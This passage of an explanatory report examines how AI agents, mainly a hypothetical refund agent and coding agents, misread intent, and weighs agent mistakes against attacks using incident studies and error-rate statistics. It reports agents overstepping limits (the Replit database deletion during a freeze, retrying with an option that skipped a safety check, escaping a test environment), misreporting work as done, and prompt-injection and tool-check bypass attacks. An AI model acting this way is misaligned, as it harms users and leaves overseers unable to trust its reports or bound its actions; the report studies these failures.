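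Abstaining seems more promising when a checkable fact triggers it. In Sethi and colleagues' test, when the model wrote "FAILED", its answer honestly reported the failure more than 99% of the time. A refund agent could pass those cases to a clerk and carry on with the rest. An invented premise is harder to catch, but the shop could require the agent to copy the customer's description of the damage into each refund request. Ordinary software could then check that the words appear in the customer's message. If they don't, the agent can ask the customer what was wrong with the lamp before it pays.

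## Misread intent as a cause of wrong decisions

Asking what was wrong with the lamp gives the agent a fact, but the agent also has to know what the customer wants done about it. The agent can correctly establish that the order exists, the price is right and the policy allows a refund, and still misread the customer's intent because the customer wanted something else.

### Four forms

The refund agent could misread a request in at least four ways:

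- Wrong goal: a customer wants a new kettle, and the agent refunds the cracked one.
- Wrong target: a customer who has bought two lamps wants to return the older one, and the agent refunds the newer one.
- More action than the customer asked for: one glass in a set of six is broken, and the agent takes back the whole set.
- A question taken as an order: a customer asks whether she could still return a coat, and the agent starts the return.

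An agent can get a goal subtly wrong. In a retail case from *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026), a customer wanted refunds for two orders, each paid to the other order's payment method. If the shop didn't allow that, the customer would accept refunds to the original methods. The agent treated the first preference as the whole request.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives real examples from an internal log of incidents with the company's coding agents, which edit programs and run commands on a computer. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old parallel versions of some code. The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Another user wrote "cancel my job". The agent searched a shared computing cluster and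 tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to somebody else. Anthropic also instructs the program that screens its agents' actions to treat "can we fix this?" as a question, not an order. Anthropic published these examples without a count of the requests that went well, so they can't be used to calculate an error rate.

### Cases on the border

An agent that makes up an order number has hallucinated, while an agent that picks the wrong order from two real ones has misread the request. Other cases are harder to classify.

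Suppose a customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked and asks the shop to sort it out. One careful clerk would refund it and another would send a new one, so nobody could reliably choose right without asking. A wrong guess is still an error, but the avoidable mistake was failing to ask. In *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, an assistant fails if the request could reasonably refer to several options and it acts without asking which, even if it guesses right. Counting lucky guesses as failures overstates the losses so far, because those guesses did no harm, but it probably predicts errors over the next thousand requests better than counting only wrong guesses.

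Sometimes the shop's policy is unclear rather than the request. *DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 return scenarios built around vague clauses in Amazon's return policy, such as the rule that items must be in "unused condition". Human annotators disagreed substantially about which outcomes were plausible, and four models all reached the same outcome in only 4.2% of the scenarios. Most of these outcomes can't fairly be called misread intent, because Amazon hadn't settled what it wanted.

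An agent can also understand a rule and break it. In another of Anthropic's examples, a safety check blocked the release of some software, and the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check. Clearer wording would probably not have helped. *AGENTRX* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) separates this failure from misread intent by whether the agent's plan was right. An agent that departs from a correct plan has failed to follow instructions, while one that misinterprets the user's goal forms the wrong plan.

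One study classified 39 failed runs of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, in τ-bench's simulated shop. The agent lacked information about what the user wanted in 13 runs and misread the goal or its limits in 6. It broke instructions in 8, misinterpreted a tool's output in 8, and invented information in 1. Trouble with the user's intent therefore accounted for up to 19 failures, about half the total, compared with 9 for invention and misread tool output together. However, the agent may not have acted on a wrong guess in every run where it lacked information, and the 6 clear misreadings alone are fewer than those 9.

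### Limits that nobody states

People leave most limits on a request unsaid because a human clerk would assume them. A customer returning a lamp, for example, doesn't tell the agent to leave her other orders alone. An agent has to infer these limits, and when it fails to, it usually carries on with the task.

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li et al., 2026) tested this with 48 computer tasks. Each task had a complete version and others in which one kind of information was vague or missing. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, attempted these versions in a total of 20,160 runs. The table shows the results when the information was missing.

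| Missing from the task | Runs that completed the task | Runs that kept to the intended limits |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% |
| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% |
| Background, such as which source to use | 21.0% | 91.9% |
| The limits | 77.5% | 4.7% |

When the goal was missing, most runs ended with the work unfinished, which a user would notice. When the limits were missing, the agents finished about as often as before but broke the limits almost every time, which a user who looked only at the finished work would not notice.

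The 4.7% comes from a harsh test. Huang and colleagues removed limits from the task, placed forbidden tools within reach, and scored the agents against the missing limits, some of which no agent could have guessed. When the limits were vague instead of missing, 46.6% of runs kept to them. The experiment is good evidence that agents don't stop when nobody has told them the limits, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary requests leave out a limit that matters.

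### One gap, thousands of requests

The same misreading recurs because customers word similar requests in similar ways, and the agent interprets them all with the same model and instructions. Suppose 100 customers a day ask to return "the lamp" after buying the same lamp twice, and the agent always assumes they mean the newer order. If 3% of them meant the older one, that assumption causes three wrong refunds a day, or about 1,100 a year.

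Models seem to have habits of this kind, though not rigid ones. When Borkakoty and colleagues repeated some of their scenarios, two runs of GPT-4.1 reached the same outcome 69.5% of the time, and two runs of the open model GPT-OSS-120B did so 28.6% of the time. Some of the variation may come from the simulated customer, whose replies also changed between runs. If a shop had run GPT-4.1 twice on these cases and treated disagreement as a sign of ambiguity, it would have flagged only about 30% of them, although all were ambiguous by design.

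People don't always fix an ambiguous policy by rewriting it. Cao found that the maintainers of the simulated airline tasks had repaired seven ambiguous tasks by changing the customer's instructions or the answer key, and had left the policy unchanged. Two of the repaired tasks now have opposite answers under the same clause. One clarifying sentence in the policy would have settled both tasks and any future ones like them.

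### Acting on vague instructions

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how agents respond as instructions become less specific. The study used 69 routine jobs in running software, such as deleting an old branch or undoing a release, each based on a documented incident, security flaw or tool behaviour. Each job's instruction had 32 versions, 2,208 in all, which varied in how clearly they stated the intended action (four levels), how precisely they identified its target (four levels), and whether a mistake would stay contained or spread to shared systems (two levels). The computer environment and the correct action stayed the same. Five combinations of a model and an agent program carried out the instructions without asking anyone to approve their commands, and an automated check compared the system before and after each run.

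As the intended action became less clear, the share of runs in which the agent acted fell from 72.3% to 58.5%, so agents still acted in most runs even with the vaguest wording. When they acted, they changed the wrong thing or did more than the job required in 56% to 68% of runs, depending on the combination.

Vague targets did the most harm. When the instruction named one exact object, the agent did the right thing and nothing more in 67.9% of the runs in which it acted. When the instruction used a phrase that fitted several objects, such as "the old one", that figure was only 8.6%, and the agent changed something it shouldn't have in 75.1% of the runs in which it acted. No agent could have known which object the user meant, so the right response was to ask.

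Agents acted almost as often when a mistake could spread and be irreversible (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%). People seem to behave differently. *Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026) found in two experiments that people tend to ask for clarification in proportion to the risk of a substantial loss.

Complete instructions, which give an agent no need to hesitate even over a dangerous action, explain little of the result, because only one of the 16 combinations of action and target wording was fully specific. A more serious limitation is that only the wording signalled the danger. An agent that inspected the system would have found the same environment however dangerous the request sounded. The models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-V4, are also no longer among the strongest. Even so, a shop shouldn't count on its agent to be more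 careful with a $100 refund than with a $5 one.

### Stating what the agent may do

If unstated limits cause the problem, stating them should help. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does in *Overeager Coding Agents*, as part of a larger study with 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, but another holds the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Three of the four agent products deleted that file.

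In a smaller set of 76 scenarios, Qu and colleagues gave agents the same request with and without a paragraph stating what the user had authorised. When Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ran on the model GLM-4.6, removing the paragraph raised the share of runs with an unauthorised action from 0.0% to 17.1%. With Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, the share rose from 3.9% to 15.8%.

The effect is probably smaller in general than in these 76 scenarios. When Qu and colleagues also randomly varied the wording, the clutter in the folder and other features, the difference for Claude Code with GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6. The statement seems to help a lot with some requests and very little with others.

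General warnings also help. When Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, told agents that actions outside normal operations were strictly prohibited, most of the 12 models behaved unsafely less often. Simulated users pressed the agents to overstep, so the rates of unsafe behavior don't apply to ordinary customers.

### From coding agents to refund agents

The error rates from these coding studies almost certainly don't apply to an agent with narrow permissions. Ji and colleagues deliberately used vague wording or raised the stakes in 31 of every 32 instructions, and their agents could change almost anything in the system. Their results suggest that narrower reach helps. Agents exceeded the job's scope in 14% to 38% of runs, depending on the type of job, when the job changed one self-contained object, and in 60% to 77% when it went through shared controls, such as the routing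 of web traffic.

Well-designed tools can also make a misreading harmless. Cao found two ambiguities in the policy of a simulated shop, but neither affected any of its 114 tasks. Once the agent modified an order, the order's status changed and the tools rejected further modifications, so the agent's reading of the rule didn't matter.

Narrow permissions work best at stopping an agent from doing more than the customer asked, and only partly stop it from choosing the wrong target. If the refund tool accepts only the customer's own orders, the agent can't refund a stranger, but it can still refund the wrong lamp. It can also pursue the wrong goal, as with the cracked kettle, or treat a question about returning a coat as a request to return it.

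*CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a food-delivery company's customer service agent that can pay refunds. Inspection found failures in 4.60% of the test conversations handled by GPT-5.4, and in 1.97% of those handled by the company's own smaller model after five rounds of training on its past failures. These figures cover every cause, not just misread intent, and a failure need not involve a wrong payment. Both are still far above the 0.1% assumed for the hypothetical refund agent. The company also checks whether each failure came from the model or from the model's instructions and tools, and repairs faulty instructions directly.

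### When a question is worth its cost

An agent that is unsure what the customer wants can ask, but each question has a cost. Suppose it is 50 cents, counting the customer's time and the occasional customer who gives up. Asking before all 20,000 refunds would cost $10,000 a day, while the shop's entire expected loss is $800. Asking only the 100 customers with two lamps would cost $50 and prevent three errors worth $120. At $40 per error, a question saves money on average if the chance of a misreading is above 1.25%. Tsvilodub and colleagues similarly model people's questions by how much someone stands to lose by acting now instead of with full information.

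The difficulty is knowing which requests are unclear. *CLEAT* (2026) reports that an agent trained to ask selectively questioned 85.6% of vague instructions and judged correctly whether to ask in about 84% of all cases. That is good for a test with many vague instructions, but most refund requests are clear. If 2% of the shop's requests were unclear and the agent wrongly questioned 16% of the rest, it would ask about 340 useful questions and 3,100 needless ones a day. The questions would cost about $1,700, more than twice the cost of all the agent's errors.

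Needless questions can also fail to improve the result. *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that, in programming tasks, irrelevant or unusable answers offset any information gained from additional questions.

Other evidence suggests that an agent can be cautious without completing fewer tasks. OpenHands, one of the products that Qu and colleagues tested, asks before it continues. It took unauthorised actions in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, depending on the model, compared with 5.4% to 27.7% for the other three products. It also completed 74.8% of its tasks, slightly more than any of the others, although this figure excludes its runs that timed out. The researchers didn't measure how much of the user's time the questions took.

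Users complain more about agents that act without asking than about agents that ask unnecessarily. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) collected 6,623 reports of failures from Reddit posts. In 4.2% of them, the agent had taken a serious step without asking, and in 1.2% it had asked when it should have proceeded. This is weak evidence about which mistake does more harm, since agents that seldom ask give people little reason to complain about questions. How often Reddit users reported a type of failure was also unrelated to how often the 73 people in a follow-up survey had experienced it.

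Asking questions helps only with gaps the agent notices. Huang and colleagues estimated what would have happened if users had answered every question their agents asked. When the goal was missing, the share of completed tasks would have risen from 13.8% to 38.0%. When the limits were missing, the share of runs that stayed within them would have risen only from 4.7% to 9.4%, because agents rarely asked about limits.

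Ji and colleagues also found that agents asked more often as the target became vaguer, but not as the potential damage grew, probably because a vague target makes it obvious what to ask. The surrounding software also mattered. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in its own developer's program but 10.5% of runs in another, perhaps because the first gave it a dedicated way to ask.

In the case of the two lamps, the refund tool can check whether the customer has more than one matching order and, if so, block the refund until the customer picks one. The shop then doesn't have to rely on the agent to notice the second order.

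## Whether an agent's own mistakes outweigh attacks

Asking which lamp the customer means helps only if the customer is honest. A dishonest customer will give whichever answer gets them more money. The shop therefore has to divide its effort between stopping attackers, who try to make the agent do something it shouldn't, and preventing the agent's own mistakes. One view is that agents with limited access cause more harm by hallucinating and misunderstanding what users want than attackers do.

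"More harm" can mean more incidents, a larger total loss or a larger worst-case loss, and the answer can differ for each. The refund agent makes about 7,300 errors a year, which cost $292,000. Suppose attackers also succeed on three days a year and take $100,000 each time, the difference between the shop's normal daily payments and its daily limit. At $100 per payment, that is 3,000 wrong payments and a $300,000 loss. The agent's mistakes are then more than twice as numerous as the attackers' payments and cost about the same in total, but attacks cause by far the largest daily losses. If errors are independent, the agent's mistakes would cost $1,600 or more in a day only about once in fifty years.

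### Incidents with and without an attacker

The best evidence for the claim comes from Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*. Their system, ROGUE-AI, used language models to search for public reports of incidents involving agents between January 2025 and October 2026. It found 253, and the researchers kept the 199 they could verify in which an action chosen by the agent caused the harm.

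Of the 199 incidents, 72 did real-world harm, and 62 of those had no attacker. Researchers demonstrated another 89 on commercial products, and 88 of those involved an attacker, who usually used prompt injection (planting instructions in text that the agent reads). Only 2 of the 72 harmful incidents involved prompt injection. Of the remaining 38 incidents, 28 came from developers' own evaluations and 10 were attack campaigns described in threat reports.

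Some of this contrast is unsurprising, because security researchers set out to demonstrate attacks, but it means the answer depends on what one counts. Across all 199 incidents, those with an attacker outnumber those without by 109 to 90. The 72 leave out the 10 attack campaigns, but even if all 10 did real harm, mistakes would still outnumber attacks by 62 to 20.

Four causes account for 61 of the 72 incidents:

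- Wrong target (23): the agent acted on the wrong database, file, recipient, account or amount.
- Unchecked authority (21): the agent did roughly what someone had asked, but took a high-impact step that a human process would have limited or required someone to confirm.
- Goal overreach (10): the agent went outside the scope of its task to reach its goal, for example by escaping a test environment.
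- Instruction disregard (7): the agent broke an explicit rule.

### The Replit deletion

One of the best-known incidents happened in July 2025, when Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was trying out a coding agent from Replit. During a freeze on all changes, the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). It then told Lemkin he couldn't roll the deletion back. He recovered the data himself, but if he had believed the agent, the loss might have been permanent.

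Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced new safeguards, including automatic separation of development databases from live ones. Because that separation limits which databases the agent can access, it should also limit the damage from similar mistakes with other causes.

Wang, Alam and colleagues tested the reported cause by rebuilding the incident offline. In the rebuild, a user asks an agent to fix a broken search function during a freeze. The tests share a database with the live site, which is documented in the project's notes, and running them wipes 1,206 live records. A matched control has the same task and freeze, but its tests use a temporary database. The five models tested wiped the live records in about half of the incident sessions and in none of the 15 control sessions. Results varied widely by model, and GPT-5.6-luna kept the records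 in all 60 of its repeated sessions.

### How often agents repeat the mistakes

The researchers built 108 replications of 96 incidents in this way. Ordinary software checked the final state of files, accounts and messages for harm, because agents often misreport what they have done. The five models caused harm in 18% to 33% of incident sessions and in at most 1% of control sessions.

Every incident session contained a hazard that had already caused trouble once, so these are not error rates for ordinary work. If one task in 1,000 contained such a hazard and the agent failed to avoid it a quarter of the time, the agent would cause harm in one task in 4,000.

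The study also reports that it reproduced the harm in 89% of its 108 replications, which is accurate but somewhat generous. The five models reproduced it in 57 (53%). Older or weaker models reproduced it in another 23, and 16 more replications produced the harm only after the researchers revised them, for example by giving the agent more turns. Newer models may do better. On 63 of the replications, Claude Sonnet 5.5 caused harm in 12% of sessions, compared with 15% to 35% for the five models.

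The table shows the share of incident sessions with harm, split by whether the replication included an attacker. The last two columns cover attacks that used planted instructions and attacks that used malicious tools or packages.

| Model | No attacker | Any attacker | Planted instructions | Malicious tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 20% | 16% | 7% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 24% | 26% | 9% | 73% |
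| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26% | 13% | 0% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 31% | 32% | 22% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 29% | 37% | 28% | 67% |

Wang, Alam and colleagues emphasise that all five models did more harm without an attacker than with planted instructions. But across all types of attack, three of the five did slightly or clearly worse with an attacker than without one. Current models seem to have become fairly good at resisting planted instructions while remaining very vulnerable to another kind of attack.

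Harm depended much more on the situation than on the model. Differences between replications explained 75% of the variation in harm rates, while differences between models explained only 2%. In 30 repeated sessions, GPT-5.6-luna caused harm every time in some replications and never in others. A shop whose systems contained such a hazard might therefore see the same error in every case that reached the hazard, rather than occasionally.

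### Do the labels mean hallucination or misread intent?

The 62 incidents without an attacker are good evidence that agents' own mistakes cause most of the publicly reported harm. But the claim is about two particular causes, and ROGUE-AI's labels don't match them.

Fabrication, the label closest to hallucination, covers only 6 of the 199 incidents, but that count understates how often hallucination causes harm. The label applies only when an agent asserts something false and somebody relies on it. If the refund agent made up an order number that happened to belong to a stranger and refunded that order, the label would probably be "wrong target".

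The "wrong target" category covers more than one kind of error. An agent that refunds the newer lamp when the customer meant the older one has misread the customer's intent. Refunding 54 euros instead of 54 dollars also counts as a wrong target, but the agent may have understood the customer perfectly. In one of the 72 incidents, an agent that was supposed to send a small amount of cryptocurrency likewise got the unit wrong and transferred $441,000.

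"Unchecked authority" can be hard to distinguish from misread intent. If an agent publishes internal screenshots because nobody told it not to, it could have misread what its user authorised, or the user could have been wrong to give it permission to publish. The first reading fits the definition of misread intent, since people leave many limits unstated, but it makes almost any harmful action a misreading.

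Whether an agent's own mistakes outweigh attacks depends on what counts as a mistake. If only fabrication counts, mistakes account for at most 6 of the 72 incidents, fewer than the 10 that involved an attacker. Including wrong-target errors raises the count to at least 23, and adding unchecked authority raises it to at least 44.

The replications suggest that not all of these were cases of misread intent. Wang, Alam and colleagues took 208 sessions that had ended in harm, returned to the step that caused it, and had the model choose again with one thing changed. In 63 sessions, removing the task's request for the step, or the pressure to take it, at least halved the rate of harm. In 53, a warning about the hazard at least halved the rate, whether it came early or late. In 42, the model usually took the harmful step even when warned immediately beforehand. Some sessions had more than one cause.

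The agents had usually understood the task but not what their action would do. In a separate check of 164 harmful sessions, an earlier tool result had shown the hazard in 64, but the agent never named it before acting. The remedy that worked best in these tests was adding a note naming the hazard and its consequence after each tool result, rather than asking what the user wants. With this note, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in 1 of 40 sessions. With a neutral note of the same length, the five models caused harm in 83% to 98% of sessions.

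An agent can therefore do harm without inventing anything or misunderstanding anyone. Suppose a software change makes the shop's refund tool charge a restocking fee unless the agent selects a certain option. An agent that overlooks the option will refund customers too little, even though it understands what they want and has its facts right. The evidence supports the claim for agents' mistakes in general, but much less clearly for hallucination and misread intent alone.

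Customer-facing agents, the closest match to the refund agent, account for 5 of the 199 incidents. Two are labeled fabrication, two planted instructions and one unchecked authority. Fabrication makes up a far larger share here than in the whole collection, but one more case could change the order. Adding the ten incidents with payment and trading agents gives 15, of which 7 have a label that points to an outsider's influence and 8 do not. This split is much more even than 62 to 10, although some of the 15 were only demonstrations.

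### Other collections give a closer result

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 public records from 2022 to 2026 and separates harm to real people or companies from demonstrations. Of the records with real harm, 92 involve attacks in the wild and 87 involve failures without an attacker. These totals include machines such as self-driving vehicles. Among generative AI systems that acted themselves, attacks account for 44 records and failures for 34.

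The two studies' results probably differ mainly because they count different things. ROGUE-AI excludes agents whose owners used them maliciously and lists attack campaigns separately from real-world harm. The registry has a category for misuse, so some of its attackers may have been using their own agents. The registry also starts three years earlier, and most of the growth in ROGUE-AI's collection came from incidents without an attacker, which rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 between January and October 2026. Kumar and colleagues disclose as a conflict of interest that their employer sells security products for agents.

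*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) covers a larger collection of reported incidents but doesn't count attacks separately. It classifies 695 incidents from two public databases by what went wrong between the agent and the people it affected, and an incident could have several types of failure. In 453 incidents, a person took part at each step (low autonomy), and in 242 the agent took the lead (high autonomy).

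| Type of failure | Low autonomy | High autonomy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent went beyond what the user had delegated | 170 | 91 | 261 |
| Users couldn't tell where information came from | 184 | 40 | 224 |
| Nobody noticed an error before it had effects | 114 | 38 | 152 |
| Users didn't know they were dealing with an AI, or its role | 63 | 25 | 88 |
| Users couldn't easily pause or restrict the agent | 45 | 36 | 81 |
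| Users saw the problem too late to stop it | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| The agent's behaviour drifted over time | 43 | 13 | 56 |
| Users became unhealthily dependent on the agent | 49 | 5 | 54 |
| Permissions spread beyond their original purpose | 16 | 28 | 44 |
| An attempt to stop the agent or involve a person failed | 25 | 17 | 42 |
| Nobody could properly repair the harm | 22 | 20 | 42 |
| Users couldn't see what the agent was doing | 19 | 19 | 38 |

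Of these failures, going beyond what the user had delegated is the closest to misread intent, and it appears in 38% of incidents at both levels of autonomy. Unclear sources, which include invented articles and quotations, appear in 41% of low-autonomy incidents but 17% of high-autonomy ones. This may help explain why ROGUE-AI, which covers only actions taken through tools, contains so little fabrication. Wang, Zhu and colleagues caution that their counts describe published incidents, not how common each failure is in use, but they note that in many incidents there was no adversary and the agent had misread an ordinary request.

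One of their high-autonomy cases closely resembles the Air Canada dispute. A support agent for the coding tool Cursor, which signed its messages "Sam", explained a login fault by citing a rule that limited customers to one device. No such rule existed, and nobody had attacked the agent. Some customers reportedly cancelled their subscriptions.

Developers of agents also tend to worry about mistakes. In *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers working on agents for customer support, computer systems and other uses. Their concerns included inaccurate models (raised by 19 developers), leaks of sensitive information (14), attacks on the agent's tools and data (10), agents breaking their policies (8), compounding errors (7) and unauthorised use (3).

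Those categories overlap. The category for attacks on tools and data includes a case in which a security team caught an agent trying to find and delete a computer's root folder, apparently with no attacker involved. A leak can be an accident or a theft. The interviews also reflect what developers at one company think about, which depends on what threatens their product as well as on how much harm each problem does.

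### What public records leave out

Small losses rarely become public, and an agent with bounded access causes mostly small losses. Probably none of the refund agent's 7,300 errors a year would appear in these collections. One small loss that does appear occurred when a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. This error probably became public only because the customer was a journalist.

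Complaints from ordinary users give some idea of what is missing. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) searched 16,586 problem reports about coding tools and confirmed 547 failures that had occurred in normal use. They rated 326 of them high or critical in severity. In one of these, an agent set up an unnecessarily expensive database at $375 a month, and the developer noticed only six months later, when a $2,400 bill arrived. The study looked only for accidents, so it can't show whether they outnumber attacks, but it found far more of them than ROGUE-AI did.

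Small thefts can also go unnoticed, so the missing cases are not all mistakes. But the refund agent makes 20 errors a day whether or not anyone attacks it, and attackers would have to succeed 20 times a day at this shop to cause as many wrong decisions. So for agents that make many decisions, mistakes probably outnumber successful attacks, even though the collections disagree.

Total loss is much harder to compare. Kumar and colleagues left financial losses out of their analysis because too few sources reported them, and their registry counts an attack campaign as one record, however many victims it has. In the shop, attackers could match the $800 daily cost of the agent's errors with eight undeserved $100 refunds a day. Nobody has published the data needed to show whether real attackers take more or less than that.

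Most published incidents also involve agents with much broader access than the refund agent. Coding agents account for 67 of ROGUE-AI's 199 incidents, and data loss was the most common real-world harm, occurring in 32 of the 72. A refund agent without access to a database can't delete it. Narrow access would have prevented many of the 62 mistakes, so that total is weak evidence of how the remaining mistakes compare with attacks.

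Counting reports doesn't give a fair comparison of attacks and accidents, because the two are also reported differently. Researchers publish attacks they have demonstrated, often before anyone has been harmed. A single website supplied 75 of the 336 registry records in which a generative AI system acted, and none of those 75 involved real harm. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Predictable Paths* that safety reports concentrate on harm a system does to others, while security reports concentrate on what an attacker did to the system.

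Finally, language models chose many of the labels. In ROGUE-AI, two models labelled each incident, and a third settled the 134 cases in which they disagreed. One of the researchers checked 30 incidents and agreed with the attacker and cause labels for all of them. Another check had a model relabel the 72 harmful incidents without seeing the earlier labels, and 66 of its labels for whether there was an attacker matched the earlier ones. Even if the other six incidents had all been wrongly labelled as having no attacker, 56 of the 72 would still have had none.

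The causes are less certain, because the model agreed on only 55 of the 72. This uncertainty affects the claim about hallucination and misread intent, which depends on how a few labels are distinguished. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* also relies on a model, Claude Opus 4.7, to score how far agents overstepped their tasks and how deceptive they were. The registry used two human reviewers instead, but the second could see the first one's labels, so the review didn't measure how often two people would agree independently.

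### An average doesn't describe an attacker

An error rate measured on ordinary requests weights each failure by how often customers trigger it. Suppose an unusual request always makes the refund agent wrongly pay $100, but only one customer in a million writes it. The failure adds $2 a day to the expected loss, so the shop might reasonably ignore it. An attacker who discovered the request could send it 1,000 times in a day and take $100,000, while the model remained just as accurate on ordinary requests.

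Mistakes can repeat as attacks do, and an outdated returns policy can produce thousands of identical errors. But an attacker looks for failures, exploits the most profitable one and tries another when the shop fixes it. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that most security tests use a fixed attack, and that defences usually perform worse when the attacker can adapt.

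ROGUE-AI's results are consistent with this. With checks on the agent's tools in place, the five models together caused harm in about 4% of sessions. In versions of the replications designed to get past those checks, the rate was 28%. Only some replications had such versions, so the two rates don't compare exactly the same cases, but the gap is large.

The small number of recorded attacks may also be temporary. Pustozerova and colleagues, who consulted 23 experts from universities and companies, acknowledge that few attacks on AI systems have caused documented harm in operation. They think this is because attackers prefer cheaper and more reliable methods, such as stealing passwords. If they are right, the low count doesn't show that agents resist attacks well, and it could rise as agents handle more money and become more worthwhile targets.

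Attackers are probably the greater danger to an agent with limited access in the worst case. Mistakes can be just as destructive when access is broad, as the Replit deletion and the $441,000 transfer showed. But when permissions cap each loss, a large total loss requires many bad decisions in a short time, and an attacker has a reason to cause them.

Defences against attackers can add to the agent's mistakes. The survey describes a hypothetical defence that stops 95% of attacks but wrongly flags 40% of legitimate actions. In the shop, it would hold up about 8,000 legitimate refunds a day, 400 times the number of errors the agent makes itself. The shop would need to test such a defence on honest customers as well as on attacks.

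## How small an error rate testing can establish

Testing an agent on honest customers can show, at best, that its error rate is probably below some level, not that it never makes mistakes. That level depends mainly on how many cases the shop tests.

### The rule of three

Suppose the shop tries the refund agent on n randomly chosen requests and finds no errors. If errors are independent, an agent with error rate p gets through the test with probability (1 − p)^n. The usual upper bound is the value of p that would make a clean test only 5% likely:

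(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if an agent makes no errors in n independent trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its error rate is about 3/n. For an agent that handles 20,000 refunds a day, 3,000 trials without an error give a bound of 0.1%, which would still allow 20 errors a day. Lowering the bound to 0.005%, or one error a day, takes 60,000 trials without an error, or three days of refunds.

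Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that 95% confidence in a bound means a system worse than the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of passing the test. The shop can't conclude from 3,000 clean trials that the error rate has a 95% chance of being below 0.1%, because that chance also depends on what the shop had reason to believe about the agent beforehand.

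Even a good agent will often fail a test that allows no errors. An agent that averages half an error a day would average 1.5 errors in 60,000 trials, so it would have only a 22% chance of making none. One error in the test raises the upper bound on the error rate from one a day to about 1.6, and two errors raise it to about 2.1.

Somebody also has to check the results. At one minute per decision and $20 an hour, checking 60,000 refunds would cost $20,000, as much as the agent's errors cost in 25 days at the assumed rate of 20 a day. The shop might reasonably settle for 6,000 trials, which would cost $2,000 to check and, if none contained an error, give an upper bound of ten errors a day.

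The bound is much weaker for unusual requests. A random sample of 3,000 requests would contain only about 150 disputed returns, so even if the agent handled them all correctly, the bound on its error rate for them would be about 2%. If the shop suspects these cause most of the errors, it should test more of them and then weight the results by how often each kind of request occurs in actual use.

The rule also assumes that the test cases are a random sample of what the agent will face, that errors are independent, that neither the agent nor the policy changes after testing, and that the checkers recognise every error. If the checkers miss half the errors, the bound doubles to 6/n.

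### Errors that look like successes

A test can easily miss errors if it relies on the agent's own account of what it did. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a hotel guest who asks a support agent for a quiet room. The agent finds the booking and says it has added the request, but the field for special requests is still empty, which the guest discovers at check-in.

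The ThinkingBox testing system looks for such failures in a company's records rather than in the conversation. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) used it to test 18 models on 507 workflows, including refunds, booking changes and insurance requests, at five fictional companies. A simulated customer makes each request and gives further details when the agent asks. Software then compares the final records with those a correct run would leave. The agent can take any steps to reach the correct records, but it fails if any change is wrong, missing or unnecessary.

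In one run, a newly promoted employee asked for write access to an internal program. The tool returned an error because the employee already had read-only access, which the agent should have revoked first. The agent replied that it had updated the access, although nothing had changed.

Some false successes produce no error message. In another run, an insurance customer asked for more time to make a $210 payment. The agent saw that she had already received two payment arrangements in the past year, the most the policy allowed, and granted a third. Every tool call that changed the records worked.

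In 85% of 79,853 failed runs by 12 models, the agent ended the conversation normally, with a final message that marked the task as done and contained no question. In 67%, the agent had also used a tool that changes data, and the last tool response contained no explicit error. A company that counted only abnormal endings as errors would have found about 12,000 of the failures.

The refund agent's test should therefore count a decision as right only if the payment records show the right amount, order and customer. But the final records can't show every error. In 477 of the 507 workflows, the software doesn't check what the agent tells the customer at the end, so an agent that makes the right change and then misdescribes it still passes. The shop also needs to check what the agent promises customers, as the Air Canada case showed.

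The highest success rate on ThinkingBox's 98 retail workflows was 82.2%, far below the 99.9% assumed for the refund agent. A real refund agent wouldn't necessarily get 18% of its decisions wrong, because Li and colleagues don't claim that their workflows represent ordinary business, and they count small omissions as failures. One agent correctly told a customer the status of a complaint about a missing parcel, but failed because it didn't also put the complaint on hold, as the policy required. The simulated customers also sometimes made things up. Two AI judges flagged 6.3% of the customers' follow-up messages as unsupported, though human reviewers confirmed only about half of a sample of those flags.

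### Repeated runs are not new cases

Li and colleagues ran each of 507 workflows 20 times, which makes 10,140 runs per model. If a model passed every run and each run counted as a separate trial, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.03% on its error rate, or about 6 errors a day for the refund agent. But if all 20 runs of a workflow always had the same result, the test would contain only 507 separate trials. The bound would then be 0.6%, or about 118 errors a day.

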